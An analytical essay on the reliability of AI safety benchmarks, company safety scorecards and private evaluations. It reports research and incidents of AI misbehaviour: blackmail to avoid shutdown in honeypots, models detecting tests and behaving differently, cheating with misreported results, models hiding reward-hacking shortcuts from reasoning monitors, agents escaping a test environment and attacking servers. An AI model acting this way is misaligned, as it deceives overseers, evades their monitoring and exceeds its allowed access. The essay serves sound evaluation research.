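Most safety benchmarks are static tests for unwanted behaviour, such as repeating falsehoods or helping with a crime. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much of what these benchmarks measure is general capability. They reduced each model's results on a range of capability tests to a single number, then correlated that number with its safety scores. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, correlated closely with capability. Safety scores on tests of hazardous knowledge fell as capability rose, because more capable models know more about weapons.

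Sometimes the choice of scoring rule determined how closely a safety indicator tracked capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, also improves when the model is right more often, and it tracked capability very closely. A measure of calibration error alone hardly tracked capability.

A safety score that closely tracks capability adds little to what people already know about a model, though it may still be accurate, since a more capable model may repeat fewer falsehoods. If the correlation is 0.9, capability explains 81% of the variance in the safety score, leaving at most 19% for everything else, including noise. A developer can also present a bigger model as a safety advance without having done any safety work.

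More recent work has found problems that correlations with capability wouldn't reveal. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds. More than half used a contested definition of what they were measuring, or no definition, and nearly half offered no argument or evidence that they measured it. The paper also discusses RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used safety test that relies on Perspective API, an automatic detector of abusive language. The detector has known biases and is about to shut down, so future scores will need a different detector and may not be comparable with past ones.

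Training models to do well on public safety tests is also getting easier. Anthropic had Claude autonomously train other models to improve on public benchmarks for common failures, including deception and *sycophancy* (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The value of such training depends on whether the improvement carries over to situations outside the benchmarks.

### Training on cases like the test

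*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared training on cases like the test with training on quite different material. It measured behaviour with *honeypots*, fictional situations in which a model has an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model learns that the person about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

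The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining a very similar temptation, which reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about ethics reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

Training on similar cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of situations. Anyone who saw only the earlier scores would think the problem was almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

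The team then tried examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These are much less like the honeypots, where the AI itself faces the dilemma. Training on them produced the same improvement on the honeypots with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did best in the audits. Two models can therefore have nearly the same honeypot score but behave quite differently elsewhere, depending on how their developers trained them. The audits show the difference between useful and empty training, much as graduation records did in the study of Brazil's university entrance exam.

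Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two models that Anthropic trained on cases like the honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, though Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways.

Anthropic conducted the audits itself, and they cover a limited set of failures. They would probably also lose their value if a developer trained models on similar cases.

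### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently in a test even if nobody trained it for that test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution. In the paper's worked example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning it has aims its developer doesn't want. A misaligned assistant would put security flaws in 1% of its work. The assistant passes 1,000 tests without a flaw. If a misaligned assistant behaved the same in tests as in ordinary use, it would do that only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the company could be almost certain that its assistant is safe.

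This reasoning assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in real use. The table extends the example to a misaligned assistant that recognises some of the tests and always behaves well in those.

| Share of tests it would recognise | Chance it is misaligned after 1,000 passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 99% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% |

If the assistant would recognise 90% of tests, the company needs ten times as many tests to be as confident as before. If it would recognise all of them, the company can't learn anything from any number of passes.

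Models are getting better at recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research, by the lab Neo Research, found the same ability in Kimi K2.6.

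Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, looked at how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose in their reasoning. A model that thinks a test is about finishing the job, for instance, might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

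In a smaller experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave two Claude models a honeypot that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. One model behaved much better when told about the test.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
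| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

One sentence doubled the newer model's apparent lead in honesty, from 23 points to 46. If both models had responded to it equally, the lead would not have changed, just as equal gaming does not change a ranking.

The two studies may not conflict. The added line told the models what the benchmark measured, so it resembled OpenAI's descriptions of a test's purpose more than its bare statement that a test was taking place.

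In a broader set of honeypots that peralice helped to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and some of its descriptions of its solutions gave numbers that didn't match its code. Overall, peralice thought the two models lied and exploited weak grading about equally often. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If peralice is right, the newer Fable 5.2 looked more honest on the honeypots mainly because it was better at spotting them.

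Recognising a test is a skill, so this is another way safety scores can track capability. The error is also hard to correct for. It made models look less safe in OpenAI's comparison and safer in peralice's, so a reader who knows only that a model can recognise tests doesn't know whether to raise or lower its score.

### What company scorecards measure

Safety scorecards grade companies instead of models. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Fortune (2025) reported that a panel of academics and governance experts reviewed public documents and survey answers for the December 2025 edition. Five of the eight companies answered the survey. The American Bazaar describes 35 indicators in six areas, covering topics such as risk assessment, whistleblower protection and support for safety research.

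| Edition | Companies | Highest grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | Anthropic, C | Meta, F |
| December 2025 | 8 | Anthropic, C+ | Alibaba Cloud, D− |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, C+ | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

In 2024, every company except Anthropic got a D+ or worse, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By summer 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had risen to a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the latest scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives 0.65 for xAI, 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for Mistral. Small disagreements among the graders could hardly explain such a wide gap between the leaders and the companies at the bottom.

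Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The number of companies also changed, and the grades depend on expert judgement, so small changes in rank are less informative than the broad grouping.

Some of the improvement seems real. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers. Both take more effort than writing a policy, although neither proves that OpenAI's models became safer.

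The reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had diluted or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems crossed certain danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index can identify which companies do more than their rivals, but a high rank doesn't mean that a company is keeping its earlier promises. The overall grade also combines very different areas, so it can hide a low grade in one of them. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic got a C+ overall, even though every company got a D or an F for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than people.

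The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as their training data, their models' risks and how people use the models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The 2024 and 2025 averages aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

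Companies respond to this index. In 2024 the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators on average, which accounts for most of the 21-point rise. A transparency index is meant to encourage such disclosure, though in a safety index it would look like paperwork. It becomes a problem only if readers take openness about a risk as evidence that the company has reduced it, since a company could score well by publishing a full account of a dangerous model.

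### What outsiders can check in developers' reports

Large developers also publish their own safety reports, and outsiders can at least check when these appear and what they cover. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, noted that Google's report came out weeks after the model's release, and quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager". The campaign group PauseAI argued in its *Open Letter Background Information* that the release broke commitments Google had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

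Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, with sections on independent testing for several kinds of risk and one on whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. This gives critics much more to examine but doesn't make the findings easier to verify. An outsider can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but can't inspect the training process, try unreleased versions or see the questions in a secret test.

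Reports can also miss risks that nobody has yet learned to measure. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. That matters because developers read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. People discovered this ability only after the model's release, because the benchmark for it didn't exist at the time.

The Gemini 4 Argon report includes an experiment on this kind of monitoring that outsiders could not have run on Google's own training system. In a passage Cheng quotes, Google estimates what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Under such pressure, a model might take fewer shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without properly doing the task), or it might merely stop writing about them.

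Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose a monitor catches every shortcut the model mentions and no others. It would catch 89 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and 64 of every 100 at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the number caught would fall from 89 to 80. A developer that tracked only the number caught would report a 10% improvement even though shortcuts had become more common. Counting the terms themselves would be even more misleading, suggesting a 61% improvement.

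Google examined one small training run that was not part of any released model, so the figures don't show how often this happens elsewhere. In a similar run where the scoring process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the first run, though the comparison doesn't establish that it caused the extra shortcuts.

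The Google and Anthropic experiments show two ways training can make a safety measure unreliable. In Anthropic's, training reduced the behaviour that the test measured, but only in situations similar to the test, a problem that new test cases could reveal. In Google's, training hid evidence of the behaviour, so detecting it requires checking the solutions themselves.

Both companies published results that make their own safety measures look less reliable, which is a point in favour of developers' reports. But each company chose what to publish, and outsiders can't tell how many similar experiments remain private.

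### Who relies on safety indicators

There is little direct evidence on how people use public safety indicators. For capability scores, there are at least a small interview study and investor surveys, but there is no known comparable study of safety scores.

Branford and Kraft point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be benchmarked for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that the results help determine whether a company may sell such a system. The tests therefore have legal consequences, but this doesn't show that officials consult public rankings or company scorecards. Regulators also can't abandon a legally required test as easily as a buyer can stop reading a leaderboard.

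Journalists use the AI Safety Index. Fortune and Axios reported the grades, and a picture caption in The Independent wrongly implied that the researchers had rated ChatGPT and Gemini rather than the companies. eWeek, by contrast, warned readers that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in real use. News coverage gives companies a reason to care about their grades, but it doesn't show that readers act on them.

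Public evidence that investors use these safety scores is lacking. Investors might care about them because of lawsuits or regulation, but that is speculation.

The clearest discounting of test results comes from the developers who run the tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining static tests with monitoring during training and use, simulations of real use, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour. It also discusses the limits of each method. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use, which could eventually show how much weight a test result deserves.

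No regulator, investor or major news outlet appears to have announced that it has stopped using public safety indicators. This is weak evidence that they trust the indicators, because most of them have nothing better. A bank that doubts a coding benchmark can run its own trial, but to check a safety grade it would have to look for failures that may occur once in 100,000 conversations. It may therefore keep quoting a grade it barely believes, or stop measuring safety and choose a model by price.

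## Private and bilateral evaluation and what it costs in transparency

OpenAI withdrew its support for two public coding benchmarks partly because models had seen the answers. Keeping the questions secret is an obvious remedy because it makes a test harder to game, but people who didn't run the test then have to take its scores on trust. How much they have to trust depends on whether the testers hide the questions, the procedure for choosing and scoring them, or the results.

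### Four kinds of private test

*In-house tests* are tests that a company writes and runs itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", its own coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and did not reveal what the test contains or how it was checked. Companies that buy AI models also run in-house tests, usually on samples of their own work.

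*Public rankings with hidden items* show everyone the scores but not the questions. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards do this for areas such as coding and maths.

Outside testing arranged by the developer is one form of bilateral evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

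Another form of private evaluation is *government testing by agreement*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The table shows who typically sees what.

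| Arrangement | Items | Procedure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house tests | The company | The company | The company, which may publish some |
| Public ranking with hidden items | The operator | The operator, which usually publishes an outline | Everyone |
| Outside testing arranged by the developer | The tester, and sometimes the developer | Both | Both, and the public if the terms allow |
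| Government testing by agreement | The institute and its partners | The institute, which may publish an account | The institute and the developer, and the public if the institute reports them |

### What private tests gain

New questions can change how models rank. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of problems designed to match GSM8k, a public test of school maths. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that models in the Phi and Mistral families were up to 13% less accurate on the new problems. The losses varied between models, so one that led on GSM8k could trail on GSM1k.

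Correcting the questions in a public test can also change how models compare. Vendrow and colleagues corrected errors in GSM8k to produce GSM8k-Platinum. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. A private test may therefore rank models differently from a public one only because it has fewer mistakes.

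In 2023 one user found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones (cited in Truong, Wang and colleagues, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*). If GPT-4 had been equally good at both sets, all ten successes would have fallen among the older problems only about once in 185,000 tries. The recent problems may have been harder, though, and the check covered only one model. None of this evidence compares today's leading models on matched public and private tests, the comparison a buyer would most like to see.

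Using a hidden test can also expose its questions. A tester who uses a developer's online service has to send it every question in full, and Truong and colleagues point out that the developer could store the questions and later train on them. The test is therefore sure to be new only the first time each developer's models take it. Scale deals with this by blocking models that may have seen the questions. Testers can also avoid the problem by running downloadable models on their own computers.

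An operator can discourage gaming by hiding how it weights the parts of a score. Truong and colleagues discuss a model of this by the economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer. Suppose a developer has enough time to add ten points to its coding score, ten to its writing score or five to each. If coding counts for 80% of the overall score, putting everything into coding adds eight points and an even split adds five. Suppose instead that the operator announces it will secretly toss a coin to decide whether coding or writing counts for 80%. Putting everything into coding then adds either eight points or two, which is five on average, while an even split adds five for certain. A developer that dislikes risk will choose the even split and improve both skills, but one that doesn't mind risk has no reason to switch from coding.

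For many buyers, a private test's fit to the job matters more than its secrecy. Suppose a company is comparing models that on average answer about 80% of its customers' emails well, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between models. A public score that has no random noise but correlates at 0.6 with success on those emails explains 36% of the variance in success. A test on nine of the company's own emails explains about as much, and a test on 100 explains 86%. The company's test works only if the emails are typical and someone can judge the answers correctly.

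### What everyone else loses

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun Expert-SWE, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5.5's gain of 4.6 points reflects better programming or training on similar tasks. By contrast, OpenAI could find the broken tasks in Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro because those tasks were public.

Companies also choose which private results to publish. At the launch of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported an internal coding evaluation that compared the model only with its predecessor, according to Ganhotra. If a new model is no better than the old one and its developer compares them on ten independent tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will show a gain that passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the developer publishes only that test, readers will wrongly conclude that the new model is better.

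Developers can be selective with public benchmarks too. Branford and Kraft recount that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But Chatbot Arena could test the version of Llama 4 that people downloaded, and its much lower rank revealed the difference.

Results from different private testers are also hard to combine. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on the security company's own hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any of the "Elite" ones. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every run that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.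 Both testers found the newer model better, but Irregular's challenges still leave plenty of room for improvement, while breaking into the institute's hardest network no longer distinguishes the best models from each other. Because the two sets of results have only two models in common, nobody can reliably convert one into the other.

Separate testing also means paying for similar work several times. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs probably cost only about $2,000 in model use, at a typical $168 each. Nearly all the expense is therefore in creating the test, and ten organisations that each build their own will pay it ten times. Esposito and Zhang argue that companies' private testing adds up to an enormous expense without creating a shared stock of tests, though they don't measure the cost. Some repetition is unavoidable because a hospital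 and a law firm need different tests, but they could share a test of whether a model leaks confidential documents.

Small users lose the most from private evaluation. A ten-person business can't ask OpenAI for an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, as the UK institute could, and it may not have anyone who can write a good test. Small developers can lose out too. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking is Broken* that the owner of a private benchmark alone controls who can take the test, what it contains and how it is scored.

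### When the tester depends on the developer

FrontierMath is a test of very difficult maths problems that Epoch AI hired expert mathematicians to write. OpenAI used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had funded the test and had agreed with Epoch AI to keep their partnership secret until o3 came out. OpenAI's promise not to train its newest model on the problems was only verbal.

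Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They don't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the o3 score may have been accurate, but the arrangement gave readers reason to be less sure of it. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer trained on a test, and that doing so would add 20 points, they should expect the score to be 2 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points, even if the developer did nothing wrong. Announcing the funding at the start and publishing a written agreement would have taken little effort and reduced that uncertainty.

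An outside tester may also depend on what a developer's employees are allowed to say. In late August 2026, METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News reported that the company gave no more specific reason.

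The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety, and they urged it to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

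It isn't clear from the public facts who is right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to improve safety, so both accounts could be partly true. There is also no evidence that OpenAI suppressed METR's findings, since METR's report came out weeks before the dismissals became public. But if employees become more cautious about what they tell testers, reports on later investigations may leave out important facts, and readers will have no way of knowing. Publishing the rules on what staff may share would at least let readers judge how freely a tester could ask questions.

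### A private test with a public report

Testers with private access can still publish their results. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute released a summary and a technical report on its Zero Energy network. The security firm SpecterOps had helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished.

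Twelve runs are enough for a fairly strong conclusion here. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

The AI Security Institute also disclosed facts that make the result less alarming. It had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Readers can therefore see that the test measured what the models can do in favourable conditions rather than what a member of the public could do with them.

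OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for hacking ability, so the findings supported the company's view. Publishing results that a developer might not welcome is better evidence of independence. The AI Security Institute did this in September, when *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still gave the institute early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

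The December report has limits as a public signal. Outsiders can't repeat the test without a version of the model that has its safeguards switched off. The report came out about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, so early customers had to decide without it. It covers only OpenAI's models, though the AI Security Institute expects to test other companies' models in future. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is broader and draws on research on more than 30 leading systems.

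### Hiding the questions but not the rules

Esposito and Zhang distinguish *item-level transparency* (publishing the questions) from *procedural transparency* (publishing who runs a test, how they write and check the questions, and when they retire them). In their model, a benchmark loses a share δ of its validity each period and gains A from new questions. If both stay constant, validity settles at A/δ. Publishing the questions raises δ because developers can train on them, while publishing the procedure raises A because it makes the operator more accountable.

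Suppose a public benchmark loses 50% of its validity each year and its operator adds 20 units. Its validity settles at 40. Hiding the questions might cut the yearly loss to 20%, which would raise that level to 100. But if the operator also keeps the procedure secret, and so puts in less effort and adds only 8 units a year, validity falls back to 40. The directions of these effects are assumptions, not findings. The model also ignores that outsiders can find broken questions when the questions are public.

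Some faults in a test are visible only to people who know how the test was made. Wohnig and colleagues describe how Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, was limited to questions that five chosen models had all failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against other models of equal ability. A reader who saw every question but didn't know how they were selected would probably miss this.

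Three proposals aim to combine secrecy with openness.

| Proposal | What the public sees | When | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private content, public design | What the test measures, and evidence that it does so | From the start | Questions, answers and scoring thresholds, with no fixed release date |
| LLM Olympiad | The rules, then the tasks, scoring code and testing software | The rules before the event, the rest after scoring | The tasks until scoring is over, and the workings of closed models |
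| Audit trail | How people checked the benchmark, what they removed, and a score on any cleaner part | With every published score | The questions, if the benchmark is private |

Truong and colleagues take the SAT as a model for tests with private content and a public design. Its publisher keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the exam is useful without seeing the questions. Similarly, the US measurement agency NIST tests companies' face recognition software on secret images and publishes detailed reports, including on how accuracy differs between demographic groups.

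A benchmark can have a good published design and still contain bad questions. OpenAI explained how engineers had checked every task in SWE-benchVerified, yet later reviewers found serious faults by reading the tasks. If the tasks had been secret, only the operator could have found those faults. Secrecy is especially worrying if the operator has a commercial interest in the results, as Scale does. Truong and colleagues warn that because Scale also supplies training data, its clients' models may have practised on tasks that resemble its tests.

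Truong and colleagues are also unclear about whether the scoring formula should be hidden. They count it as content to hide, but want operators to explain how they calculate scores. Hiding the formula makes scores harder to game, but also makes it harder to see whether the operator has favoured a client.

Cruz and Aji propose a sealed Olympiad, an event where developers know the rules in advance but not the tasks, or even the kinds of task. Developers first submit a finished model. Before scoring begins, the organisers publish a *hash* of the encrypted task file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. They then run all the models with the same software. After the event, they publish the tasks and scoring code, and people can use the hash to check that the organisers didn't swap any tasks. If the organisers find a scoring error, they must correct it and rerun every model.

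A developer has to choose one model variant before seeing the Olympiad's tasks, which prevents the winner's curse from inflating its score. The developer can still build 27 variants, and luck may affect which one does best in its own tests, but that luck won't carry over to the Olympiad.

The main difficulty is that a small set of tasks may favour some models by chance. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but on any one task the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation of the average gap is then about 4.5 points over five tasks and 1.4 points over 50. But with 50 tasks, the organisers would need 50 new ones for the next event, because developers could train on the old ones. Cruz and Aji don't report a pilot, so it is unknown whether enough experts would write tasks.

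Closed models are another weakness because they run on the developer's own computers, where the organisers can't check whether the developer has changed the model or is secretly sending questions elsewhere. Cruz and Aji would therefore list closed models separately and treat their results as less certain than those of downloadable models.

Wohnig and colleagues propose a continuous alternative, PeerBench, which replaces a fixed share of its secret questions each round and can then publish the retired ones. This spreads out the work of writing new questions, but models in different rounds are tested on different questions, so the operator has to adjust their scores to make them comparable. PeerBench also relies on a network of people to write and review questions, any of whom might leak them.

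Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, what they did to limit leaks, and which unstated requirements the tests contain. Ganhotra also wants a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

The second score can show that the overall score is inflated. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, 100 of them flawed, and a model scores 80% overall but 76% on the sound tasks. It must have passed 304 of the 400 sound tasks and 96 of the 100 flawed ones. A model that does much better on flawed tasks has probably seen the answers or benefited from weak tests.

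An audit trail is most convincing for a public benchmark, because other people can check it. Ganhotra wants audit trails for private benchmarks too, but readers would have to take the word of a company that may profit from a high score. An independent auditor could inspect the questions in confidence, but a developer that hires the auditor and controls its access could still influence what the auditor sees. Disclosure may also do little to change developers' behaviour, since some already mention possible memorisation in footnotes but still advertise the scores.

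### Does a public score get worse when large users leave?

There is no direct evidence on what happens to a public AI score when companies with good private tests stop using it, so any answer has to rely on inference.

If companies like OpenAI rely more on internal tests, they will probably have less reason to look for faults in public ones or to publish what they find. They may also contribute less money to public benchmarks, which, in Esposito and Zhang's model, already attract too little investment.

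Gaming may also decrease, as Frankel and Kartik's model implies, unless investors and fans keep rewarding high scores almost as much as before.

Esposito and Zhang's formula, A/δ, can combine these effects. Suppose that when large users leave, the supply of new questions and the damage from gaming both fall by 30%. If gaming caused all of the benchmark's yearly loss of validity, the two changes would cancel out. But if half of the loss came from models improving, which would continue anyway, the yearly loss would fall by only 15%, and validity would eventually drop by about 18%.

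The effect also depends on what the departing users publish. The public loses information when users who found and reported a leaderboard's faults leave, but not when users who only read it do. If a company that leaves publishes results from a better private test, as the UK institute does with its own tests, the public may be better informed than before.

Benchmark operators could test some of these inferences by recording who reports faults and who pays for new questions, then comparing the records from before and after large users set up private tests.
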